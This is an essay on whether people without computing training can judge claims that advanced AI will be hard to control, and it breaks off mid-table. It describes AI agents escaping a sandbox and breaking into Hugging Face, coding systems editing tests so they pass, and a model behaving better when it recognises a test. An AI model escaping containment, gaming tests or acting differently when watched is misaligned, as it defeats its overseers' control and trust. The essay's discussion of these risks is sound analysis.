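# Whether people without a computing background can judge claims that AI will be hard to control

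## What the control claim says and what judging it involves

The control claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems much more capable than today's will be hard to stop or to keep doing what their makers intend. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener, another mathematician, gave a similar warning less than a decade later, as ABC News recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). For a long time only specialists and a few enthusiasts had much reason to hold a view on the claim. In 2026 legislators and voters gained a reason too. Most of them are non-experts in computing, meaning people with no training or working experience in software or computer science, though they may well be expert in something else.

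A member of the United States Congress could hear Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compare the companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human-level intelligence) to Russian roulette, as he does in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The same member could hear Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, dismiss an AI takeover as science fiction, as he did in Seoul in October, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, points out that the other two are deeply worried, so prizes are not much help in deciding whom to believe. Voters can hear the same disagreement in TVW's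 *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), which sets LeCun against Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Scher expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

### How developers make current systems

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. Someone who builds a tax calculator types in the rates and thresholds, and if the answer is wrong, a colleague can find the faulty line and fix it.

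Developers of systems such as ChatGPT or Claude work differently. They start with a neural network, which is a very long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. A training program shows the network some text, has it predict the next piece, measures the error, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, people or other programs score the network's answers and its attempts at tasks, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers write the training program and choose the data and the scoring, but they don't write the resulting behaviour, and no one can yet work out more than a little of it by examining the numbers.

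The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and a system trained on it can fail to do what they want in two ways. If the score is flawed, the system may exploit the flaw, which specialists call reward hacking. For example, a coding system that earns points when tests pass may learn to edit the tests. Even when the score is right, the system may learn the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. A delivery robot trained only in buildings where the kitchen is at the end of the corridor may learn to find kitchens or to go to the end of corridors, and its training record would look the same either way.

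None of this shows that a badly wrong goal is likely. According to 박's report, LeCun responds that developers can fine-tune language models (train them further on chosen examples) to avoid giving dangerous answers. This often works, but fine-tuning is more training, so it leaves open what exactly the system has learned.

### Alignment, containment and instrumental convergence

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals are. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, spell out how alignment bears on control. A system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, so alignment is sufficient. It is not necessary, because strong enough safety measures might hold a misaligned system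 too. (They add that specialists dispute whether any measures are strong enough for a highly capable system, which is a good part of the whole argument.)

The incident behind much of the alarm of 2026 shows why the distinction matters. In July OpenAI was running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It ran them in a sandbox, a test environment that should have had no internet connection. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, the agents got online by exploiting a flaw in another vendor's software, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for secret information they could use in the test. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what their makers had asked and that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. On that reading, the problem was a failure of containment, and the remedy is better engineering.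 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, saw the incident as a case of misalignment and warned that more capable agents with similar misalignment could do catastrophic damage.

Both readings fit the event. Nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in, and a sounder sandbox might well have prevented it. LeCun and Amodei disagree about later systems that may be better at finding security holes than people are at closing them, and one incident with 2026 models cannot settle their disagreement.

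Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable systems with very different goals have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown. A system tasked with curing a disease and one tasked with winning at chess both do worse if someone switches them off and better with more computers. The thesis does not require malice or a wish to live. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats it as the most common reason for expecting that a misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. The thesis also has some mathematical support. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and colleagues that, for reinforcement-learning agents, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The proof concerns agents that maximise their reward perfectly, and how closely trained networks resemble such agents is an empirical question.

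Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) quote her among the sceptics in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Her remark does not rebut instrumental convergence, because that thesis is about what follows from having a goal and leaves open which goals a system has. Her remark does conflict with the claim that training may give a system the wrong goals, though she would need to explain why good values should arrive along with intelligence.

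### The parts of the claim

In public argument, the control claim is usually a chain of six claims, and judging them takes different kinds of knowledge.

| Part of the claim | Knowledge it calls for | A question on which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| Systems will become far more capable | Computing; economics (chips, electricity, investment) | Can AI systems take over most of AI research? |
| Training may not install the intended goals | Computing, above all machine learning | How often does a system that scores well in training pursue something else later? |
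| Testing may not reveal the failure | Computing; the design of experiments and measurements | Does a system behave the same way in a test as in real use? |
| A capable system may be hard to contain or switch off | Computer security; how organisations behave under pressure | What can the system reach, and who would notice in time? |
| Developers may go ahead anyway | Economics; politics; law | What does a company or a country lose by waiting? |
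| The remaining risk is too high to accept | Ethics; politics; an estimate drawn from the other parts | What chance of disaster would the benefits justify, and who may accept it for everyone else? |

Strictly speaking, the control claim consists of the three parts about training, testing and containment. Growing capability makes it urgent, and the last two parts turn it into an argument for action.

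On capability, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies intend to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He put the chance that they automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). LeCun holds that progress comes gradually in many fields, and that current AI mostly replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software. That exception is a problem for his view, since AI research consists largely of mathematics and software.

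Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies testing for eight properties that would make a system hard to control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters scored each study on whether it measured the intended property, covered the whole of that property, and had a result that would carry over to real use. No study scored high on the last of these. The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. This modest verdict is somewhat more credible because three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The study with the strongest methods found evidence against situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances (for instance, to tell a test from real use). However, the review covers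 models only up to mid-2025. It also notes that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests for the most dangerous properties, even with better models.

Containment is only partly a matter for security engineers. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators that agents now work so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Computing experts are also divided about control. About a third of the 111 AI experts surveyed by Field (2025) for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI.

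Whether developers would go ahead anyway is hardly a computing question. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate. Someone can accept everything the worried engineers say about training and testing and still find his warning decisive, or reject it for reasons to do with Chinese politics.

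In October, the speaker of the New York City Council, Julie Menin, asked AI company executives to quantify the worst case. "I don't know," answered Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations. She added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was acceptable (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). She took a clear ethical position on how much risk is too much but gave no estimate of the risk. That position is odd for a company that is still building AI, unless OpenAI thinks the true figure is below 1% or that others would build AI anyway. A listener without technical training can ask which of these OpenAI believes.

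Small disagreements about the parts of the claim can produce a large disagreement about the whole. Suppose one person gives each of the first five parts a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier parts hold. Multiplying these gives about 33% for all five. Someone who gives each part 0.5 ends up at about 3%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 1.6 on each part but by a factor of about ten overall. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and a single chain leaves out other ways humans could lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that this could happen through sheer disruption, without any AI gaining control. Uuk and colleagues declined to combine their eight properties into one estimate because, they said, no validated model shows how the properties fit together. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to ask a confident person which parts they accept or reject before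 asking for an overall probability.

### Judging, trusting and deciding

People who argue over who is qualified to speak about AI tend not to separate three tasks. Judging the arguments means checking whether each part is supported by good reasons. Choosing whom to trust means deciding which specialists to believe, and it can end in deference, which is adopting a belief because experts hold it, without judging their reasons. Deciding what to do means choosing a law, a policy or how to vote, and people can't wait for certainty before doing that.

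Some American legislators have turned to expert testimony to judge the claim. At a roundtable in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, a former Navy SEAL, asked a panel of experts and executives whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction", as the Associated Press reported in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, rests his case on such testimony. He told the Senate that many of the world's most knowledgeable people say the technology is beyond control. Sanders is openly deferring to experts, and the worth of that deference depends on how he picked them. The three guests named in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) were Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, all of whom are on the worried side of the debate.

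Senator Josh Hawley proposed a rule without first settling whether the control claim is true. He said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, and proposed that companies pay for the harm their agents cause when the design was reckless (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). This makes a lot of sense, because crashed hospital systems are a good enough reason for liability rules whoever is right about extinction. But liability works when there is still a victim to sue, a court to hear the case and a company to pay. If the control claim is true in its strongest form, the worst outcome leaves none of these, and the rule helps only so far as fear of smaller lawsuits makes developers careful beforehand. A legislator can therefore postpone judging the arguments, but the choice of remedy still depends partly on some view of them.

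### What judging "fairly" requires

Judging a claim fairly requires matching one's confidence to one's evidence. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the New York council that humanity is more likely than not to lose control to AI on the current path. LeCun has "zero concerns". Both positions need equally strong evidence, because ruling something out altogether is also a confident forecast. A non-expert who has read two newspaper articles should not be as sure as either man, but may still reasonably think the risk serious enough to want safeguards, which does not require certainty.

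Fairness also requires holding both sides to the same standard, which people most often fail to do when judging motives. LeCun told Forlini that people in AI safety usually have an agenda to push. He himself has founded a company, AMI Labs, and argues that AI needs an entirely new kind of system. Executives who warn of catastrophe sell the products they warn about. An interest on either side is a reason to check what someone says, but it does not make the statement false.

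People also hold the lack of a computing background against both sceptics and those who warn. If it disqualifies Sanders, whose career has been in politics, it also disqualifies Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister who voiced scepticism about futuristic AI predictions while working for Meta, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who shares LeCun's view that the recent incidents were preventable. Users of LessWrong, a web forum long interested in AI risk, were already arguing about this objection in 2014.

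## The case that a computing background is necessary

The 2014 argument began in the comments under Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. Armstrong worried that people who search through possible futures for the most appealing one will end up with a future that is very good at appealing to them but may be terrible. The commenters soon moved on to the more basic question of whether an AI would misread what its makers wanted.

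Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of LessWrong's views on AI risk who also posted as XiXiDu, thought an AI was very unlikely to misread people's intentions in a dangerous way. He wrote that the whole idea of AI is to get a program to do what people mean without their spelling out every detail, and that each generation of software does this better than the last. He also argued that an AI can't threaten humanity unless it is better than humans at preventing errors. In his view, humans can't build such an AI without first becoming much better at preventing errors themselves, and people who had become that good wouldn't make the fatal mistake.

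He said that since he was "not a programmer, or computer scientist", he looked at general trends and extrapolated. Someone replied that this was a much bigger problem for his reasoning than he realised. When he asked what the prerequisites were, the answer was that he needed at least "a grasp of computer programming and CS" (computer science), meaning ordinary programming, "not even AI".

That minimum was hard to define. Kruel could write a simple web crawler, a program that fetches web pages by following links. He had also solved some programming puzzles and read a standard textbook on the language C. One commenter offered a scale based on the largest project a person has designed and written. On this scale, 100 lines of code test the mechanics, 1,000 test the ability to divide up a problem, 10,000 test the choice of concepts, and 50,000 test what the commenter called conceptual taste. The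 commenter said the scale had nothing to do with AI, and did not specify what level a person must reach to judge whether AI could end the world.

The standard also had to exclude Kruel without deferring to AI professors, whose judgment many on the forum distrusted. One commenter wrote that a doctorate in conventional AI may not help with the deep questions, but that this doesn't mean someone with no training in computing can think clearly about them. This position is consistent, if convenient, but it fits poorly with a remark elsewhere in the thread that most AI programmers don't take AI risk seriously. If that was true, many people met the programming requirement and still held views closer to Kruel's than to his critics'.

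The thread contains three arguments for requiring a computing background. The first is that programmers know facts that outsiders lack. The second is that programming trains people to think exactly, because running a program exposes muddled thinking within seconds. The third is that outsiders can't tell when they have misunderstood.

### Facts that programmers know

Kruel's argument about errors contains a mistake that a programmer might be quicker to spot. People can build something that outperforms them at a task without getting any better at the task themselves. Chess programs were finding moves their programmers couldn't find well before 2014. So people might build a system that is superb at avoiding errors in pursuing its goal, but they could still give it the wrong goal. Once someone has pointed this out, though, a reader can understand it without knowing how to code.

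A second weakness is that Kruel confined his reassurance to software that people design. He allowed that an AI produced by something like evolution, or by imitating the brain, might turn out both capable and unfriendly. Today's systems are produced by training, which is much closer to those processes than to design. This fact about computing reverses much of his argument, and an outsider can learn it in an afternoon.

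Kruel's critics didn't foresee it either. The commenter who relied most on credentials claimed to be a trained computer scientist who had checked the case for worry against the research, and told Kruel to "shut up" about such matters until he had studied them. That commenter's case rested largely on AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent considers every program that could be producing what it observes, weights a program of length *ℓ* bits by 2^(−*ℓ*) so that simpler explanations count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this exactly. Crude approximations exist, but another commenter thought one of them showed almost no intelligence.

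The trained commenter thought this line of research would very probably lead to software that could plan in any environment. They also thought it a huge obstacle that nobody could encode even a simple verbal command, such as finding the shortest route home. Instead, the systems that now worry people grew out of programs that predict text, and they routinely take verbal commands. Kruel's crude extrapolation, that software would keep getting better at understanding what people mean, has held up fairly well. His further claim, that such software would also do what people mean, has held up less well, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. On the whole, it is hard to say that the people with training judged better here.

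The training did give them precision. A different commenter, who plainly knew the field, objected that writing down a loop over every possible program doesn't show how to make it run in a reasonable time. The commenter added that one could "solve" the resurrection of the dead the same way, with a loop over every possible brain. Kruel had made roughly this point when he called AIXI an unworkable model, but he couldn't say what made it unworkable, so he had no good answer to someone who insisted that the rest was engineering.

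There is a wide range between knowing nothing about AI and being able to train a model. A hospital manager can learn what happens at each stage of training, which tasks language models tend to get wrong, and what a system prompt is (the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot) without writing a program. Other facts are much harder to learn without a computing background, such as whether a mathematical result about ideal agents carries over to trained networks, or whether a fix for one kind of reward hacking will work on the next model. So the argument from facts probably shows that a person needs facts like these to defend a narrow range of probabilities for the claim that AI will be hard to control, but not to understand the claim or see why someone might believe it.

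### Programming as training in exact thought

The boldest commenter in the thread said that the ability to program was "definitely necessary" because programming teaches cognitive skills that people can't get any other way, regardless of what it teaches them about computers. Someone who confuses two ideas in a program gets an error message or a wrong answer almost at once, whereas someone who confuses them in an essay may never find out. After some years of this feedback, programmers become much harder to fool with words. That should help a lot in the debate about AI control, which relies on ambiguous words such as "goal", "want" and "understand".

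Others in the thread disagreed. One called this a "high priesthood" claim and asked which cognitive skills had been so rare before programming became widespread, some thirty years earlier. Programming also isn't the only activity that gives quick feedback on mistakes. An electrician who misreads a circuit soon finds out, and one commenter got the same effect from Coq, software that checks a mathematical proof step by step. A more moderate defender of programming dropped the word "necessary" and argued that it is the fastest and cheapest way to learn that when something fails, the fault lies in one's own instructions or one's own model of the problem. This defender thought research physicists and other engineers probably learn it at least as well, and added that most programmers apply the habit only at work.

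Psychologists have studied that last problem, which they call transfer. Near transfer is improvement on tasks like the ones a person practised, and far transfer is improvement on different tasks. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) pooled 105 studies with 539 measured effects and 9,139 participants, mostly schoolchildren. Each study compared people who had learned some programming with people who hadn't. The paper reports the gap between the two groups' average scores as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations of individual scores.

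Learning to program raised programming skill by 0.75 standard deviations and other cognitive skills by 0.47. The gain in other skills depended heavily on what the comparison group was doing. When that group did nothing special, the gain was 0.64, enough to lift an average pupil above about 74% of the comparison group. When the group received some other form of teaching, the gain was only 0.15, enough to lift the same pupil above about 56%. Around 70% of all the measured effects came from comparisons with groups that did nothing special. Much of the apparent benefit of programming may therefore come from being taught something new by an enthusiastic adult.

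The breakdown by skill does not help the claim much either.

| Skill tested after learning to program | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 |
| Mathematical skills | 0.57 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 0.44 |
| Reasoning | 0.37 |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 |
| School achievement in other subjects | 0.28 |
| Literacy | −0.02 |

These averages mix both kinds of comparison group, so most of them probably overstate the benefit of programming. The literacy tests mainly measured reading comprehension and writing, and following a long argument in prose depends largely on reading comprehension. The 95% interval for metacognition, the skill most relevant to noticing one's own confusion, runs from 0.01 to 0.88, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to very large. Scherer and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found chess lessons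 had an average effect of 0.34 on various cognitive skills, though few people would say a senator needs to play chess.

A defender can fairly object that these pupils had an average of 25 hours of lessons, many of them using visual tools in place of written code, which is nothing like the 50,000-line project at the top of the scale. But the courses studied ran from 2 to 120 hours, and longer ones produced no larger effects. The meta-analysis can't rule out that a decade of professional work changes how people think, but it leaves the claim about unique cognitive skills resting on programmers' impressions of themselves and each other. One sceptic in the thread suggested a simpler explanation for those impressions, which is that the programmers someone knows may just be smarter on average than the other people they know. If exact thinkers are drawn to programming, then a programming job is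 a rough sign of exact thinking, and many exact thinkers won't be programmers.

### Failing to notice a misunderstanding

The same commenter told Kruel that his writing showed he was confused and that he wouldn't become less confused until he had mastered the basics. This argument has the best evidence behind it, though it is irritating to hear because the person called confused can't answer it from his own perspective.

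Some of that evidence concerns the easiness effect, in which readers trust themselves more to judge a scientific topic when the text about it is easier to read. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster gave 73 German adults a booklet with four scenarios. In each, an imaginary friend wanted to know whether a medical claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. A real article on the subject followed. Two of the articles came from sources for medical professionals and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*, and the booklet concealed which was which.

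Participants found both kinds of article credible, but after reading the popular ones they agreed more with the claim, felt surer of their own understanding and saw less need to ask an expert. The researchers suggested, in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, that simple accounts may leave readers feeling they have "a fairly complete picture". Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* criticised the small sample of 73 people, but *A new dimension of simplified science communication* lists earlier and later studies in which easier texts also made readers more confident in deciding for themselves.

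The charge against non-experts who become certain after reading a popular book on AI is therefore serious, but it needs three qualifications.

The Münster experiment measured how confident readers were, but it didn't show that the confident ones were wrong. The articles reported real research, so agreeing with them may often have been sensible. Still, the readers had no good reason to feel that they no longer needed an expert.

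*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) also summarises two earlier experiments from the same research programme, in which the effect was smaller, but did not vanish, when readers had been warned that a claim was controversial or that the topic was actually very complex. Anyone who follows the news about AI has often been warned that claims about it are controversial.

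Finally, the easiness effect seems to depend on what the reader already thinks. The 2021 experiment recruited students from fields unrelated to climate science and kept 43 who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each read four short texts, which were either easy or difficult and supported a claim that either fitted or contradicted that belief. Easy writing swayed their judgment only when the claim fitted their belief. A text that contradicted it apparently reminded them of how little they knew, much as difficult writing does. If the same holds for AI, an easy book predicting disaster will make worried readers overconfident, and an easy column dismissing the risk as hype will do the same to unworried readers. A study of 43 students reading about the climate is weak evidence for that prediction, but it is a reason not to assume that easy writing misleads only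 one side.

These experiments left open whether people without technical training can find specific mistakes when they try hard. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. A language model used 27 weeks of sales data from a fictitious television maker to carry out eight tasks, such as predicting sales or finding the best price. Participants saw a plain-English account of what the model had done, but not the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and participants first had to restate its method in their own words. They were paid $8, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus.

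They still did badly. Between them they reported 79 valid flaws, but many of these were each noticed by only one person, and nobody noticed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. Some of the flaws they missed had nothing to do with statistics. The model searched for ways to raise sales only among levels of advertising and pricing that the company had already tried. None of ten people who work in marketing objected that a company might spend more on advertising than it had before. Most of them also overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks had ignored the holidays.

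An unfamiliar technical setting seems to stop people from using knowledge they already have. This is more worrying for non-experts than simple ignorance would be, because they are usually advised to apply their own expertise to the parts of the AI question that it fits. A politician who would quickly see through a rival's promise may accept a similar one from an AI company when it is presented with graphs.

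Even so, the study doesn't establish that a computing background would solve the problem. Virk and Liu tested no programmers for comparison, and they cite earlier work in which experts also had trouble finding errors in AI-written code. The way an answer is presented may matter too. In one task, the model had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the original ten participants caught this. In a second survey, 18 new participants saw answers laid out in clearly separated steps, and eight of the nine who saw the pricing task in this form caught the flaw. Only four of nine did when the researchers added alternative methods beside each step. With numbers this small, the differences could partly be luck, but non-experts seem to do better when an argument is set out in steps without added alternatives.

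*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, which mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Most people expect the opposite, as did all 36 insurance executives the researchers asked. In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then said how far they would let a chatbot write their assignments. Their willingness, on a five-point scale, was about half a point lower for every ten additional correct answers. A representative sample of 1,006 Americans showed the same pattern with other tasks. Those who knew less were more likely to find AI magical, which statistically explained at least part of their enthusiasm.

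Programmers have long suspected that people who have never written code imagine that software has a mind, and this finding partly supports them. But in a study of 1,000 people in the same series, participants who scored lower on AI knowledge were keener on AI products, more afraid of AI's impact on humanity, and inclined to think AI less capable. These slopes were all shallow (−0.09 for fear and +0.07 for perceived capability, per unit of the knowledge score).

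The claim that AI will be hard to control is about very capable systems, so people who fear AI while rating it less capable evidently fear something else, or something they haven't thought through. The result about fear is therefore not enough on its own to dismiss public worry about AI. The studies are also correlational, and they measured knowledge of AI rather than knowledge of programming. They support the limited conclusion that people who know little about AI are prone to inconsistent attitudes, which include enthusiasm as well as fear.

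Kruel had proposed a test for whether he was in this position himself. If he rejected AI risk only because he lacked an education, he wrote, he would expect critics to refute him with technical reasons he couldn't understand. Instead, he met "half-baked science fiction stories" and informal arguments that didn't convince him. A version of this test is worth keeping, because a critic who says that someone lacks the background should be able to name the step where that lack caused a mistake.

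As Kruel stated it, however, the test is flawed, because a person can be wrong for lack of technical knowledge and still be corrected without jargon. One of Virk and Liu's participants, for example, complained that the model should have used more of its data for testing than for training. That is a technical mistake, but the correction is easy to follow. A model learns only from the training data, so it makes sense to use most of the data for training and keep back just enough to check the result. Kruel therefore couldn't infer from the informality of the replies that his education was adequate. Yet the same example counts against his critics. If they could have corrected him in plain language, he didn't need to become a programmer first. He needed to listen to them, but they also needed to name the faulty step, which telling someone to study does not do.

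### The builders' charge against those who warn

In the 2014 thread, people who worried about AI used the requirement against a sceptic, but in public, people who build AI have more often used it against the worriers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, told TechCrunch in 2017 that the prominent people who call AI a threat to humanity, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, don't work in AI. He said that people who do work in it know how hard it is to get anything to function well enough to sell.

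In 2024, a departing head of safety research at OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. LeCun replied on social media that the field should first have some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the worry to demanding to know in 1925 how to make transatlantic jets safe, before anyone had invented the jet engine. Engineers made air travel safe by building aircraft and improving them over decades, and he expected AI to become safe in the same way.

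Brooks's remark is about who is speaking, and it is less accurate as a generalisation now that Hinton and Bengio are among the worried. Critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on LessWrong, often point out that he has no degree. But he wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, and their argument is the same whichever of them presents it.

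The remark does draw on real knowledge, though. Anyone who has shipped a product knows that an impressive demonstration can be years away from something that works every day, and outsiders tend to miss this. In 2017 it was a good reason to discount excited forecasts. But it bears only on the part of the control claim's larger argument about how capable systems will become, and it becomes a weaker reason for doubt as the systems improve. Experience of how hard it is to make robots do useful work is not much of a guide to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

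LeCun's aircraft comparison is a better argument, and it doesn't depend on anybody's credentials. He is right that nobody could have designed a jet's safety systems in 1925. But aviation became safe through crashes. Each one killed at most a few hundred people, investigators worked out the cause, and the industry carried on with a better design. The comparison holds for AI if its early failures will be equally survivable, which the people who warn about AI deny. Readers can see that the comparison depends on survivable failures without having built AI systems, though a builder's experience helps in judging whether weaker systems will give useful warning of what stronger ones will do.

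### How well builders understand their systems

The builders' charge assumes that people who build something understand it. That is a fair assumption for ordinary engineering but a less safe one for trained networks, as some builders openly acknowledge. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own creations work, and that these outsiders are right to be concerned. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what goes on inside a network by studying its numbers. Amodei hoped that by 2027 it would reliably detect most problems in a model.

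Researchers have since made some progress in understanding what happens inside a network. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, it reported that its researchers had found patterns inside the network connected with recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Only specialists could have made this discovery. Worryingly, it also suggests that a model may behave well in a test partly because it has recognised the test. A non-expert can understand why that matters once someone explains it.

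Even if the people who build AI systems don't understand them, their opinion of those systems is worth more than a layperson's. Doctors still can't fully explain how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but people trust anaesthetists to set the dose because they have a long record of patients, doses and outcomes to draw on. AI developers have something similar for the systems they have already built. They know a great deal about how these systems behave and which fixes have or haven't worked, so an outsider who contradicts them on such points needs a good reason.

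The control claim, however, is about systems much more capable than today's, for which no such record exists yet. A builder making predictions about them has to extrapolate from weaker systems or reason from theory. Kruel was extrapolating in 2014, with less data than most. Computing knowledge makes the extrapolation better informed, since a builder has seen more of the trend and knows more of the ways it might break. But having built systems that turned out fine is not evidence about systems nobody has built, and a builder who is certain of disaster has no such evidence either.

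## The case that computing specialists are not the right judges either

If experience building today's AI systems is a poor guide to much more capable ones, people other than the builders may be better judges. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, would turn to AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, would turn to people who study institutions, because he thinks computer scientists know little about how societies adapt to a technology. Neither man would choose judges by whether they have a computing degree, and each would exclude the other under his own standard.

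### Building AI and knowing AI safety

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) calls one type of skeptic "wrong experts", people who know a great deal about some branch of AI, such as computer vision, but have never studied AI safety. He compares them to a cement expert choosing where to put a building's emergency exits.

He is equally critical of people from outside the field. Patients listen to oncologists about cancer and ignore lawyers, he writes, but audiences readily listen to psychologists and web developers about AI. He doesn't think safety researchers need to write code, though, any more than people need to work in a laboratory to see that biological weapons could cause a pandemic. He seems to think they need to know the safety literature, so a philosopher could be better qualified than a prize-winning programmer.

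This argument has some merit. An engineer can spend a career making networks predict text better without ever asking how a network would behave if it could distinguish a test from real use. Someone who has worked on that question for years will know results that the engineer doesn't.

Still, the comparison with emergency exits is generous to safety researchers. Fire engineers learned where to put exits from real fires, but safety researchers have no more of a track record than the builders do with systems more capable than people. In a 2015 interview that Kruel published, the computer scientist Michael Littman made a point similar to LeCun's about jets, using airbags and cars as his example. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him in a longer survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, and reply that safety researchers have published a significant amount of work. That doesn't show that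 the field's methods are reliable. A better answer in 2026 is that researchers can now study reward hacking in some AI systems that people use every day.

Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about consensus. He defines AI risk denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. But when sceptics claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, he disputes the claim and adds that it would be irrelevant anyway, because nobody gets to vote on the truth. He could defend counting one majority and ignoring the other if safety researchers had a record of judging better. Instead he writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. That standard rules out every sceptic as a judge, because it treats remaining unconvinced as a sign of too little study or a lack of sharpness.

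Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy group gatekeeping, personal attacks and deference to authority as related mistakes. This criticism is fair against someone whose only argument is that safety researchers can't code. But telling an AI professor that he is the wrong kind of expert is also gatekeeping, unless the speaker explains what the professor got wrong.

Their survey also contains good evidence that people who know the safety literature reach different conclusions. They often argue with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who in 2019 put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, according to Field. Both men know the literature, so ignorance of it can't explain their disagreement.

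### What AI experts know about safety

Field's survey, the source of the earlier figure on switching off AI, is the most direct test of Yampolskiy's claim about wrong experts. Field emailed 1,090 people who had either worked in machine learning for at least a year after their degree or published a peer-reviewed paper. About 10% replied. Most names came from the author lists of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from ERA.

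Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten out of 111 people. But the percentages for the four career groups fit a total of 86 almost exactly, which would mean eight safety researchers. That group's average ratings are also all multiples of one-seventh, as though seven people had answered. The first column below therefore gives the opinions of only about seven to ten people, many of whom probably knew each other. The ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

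| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
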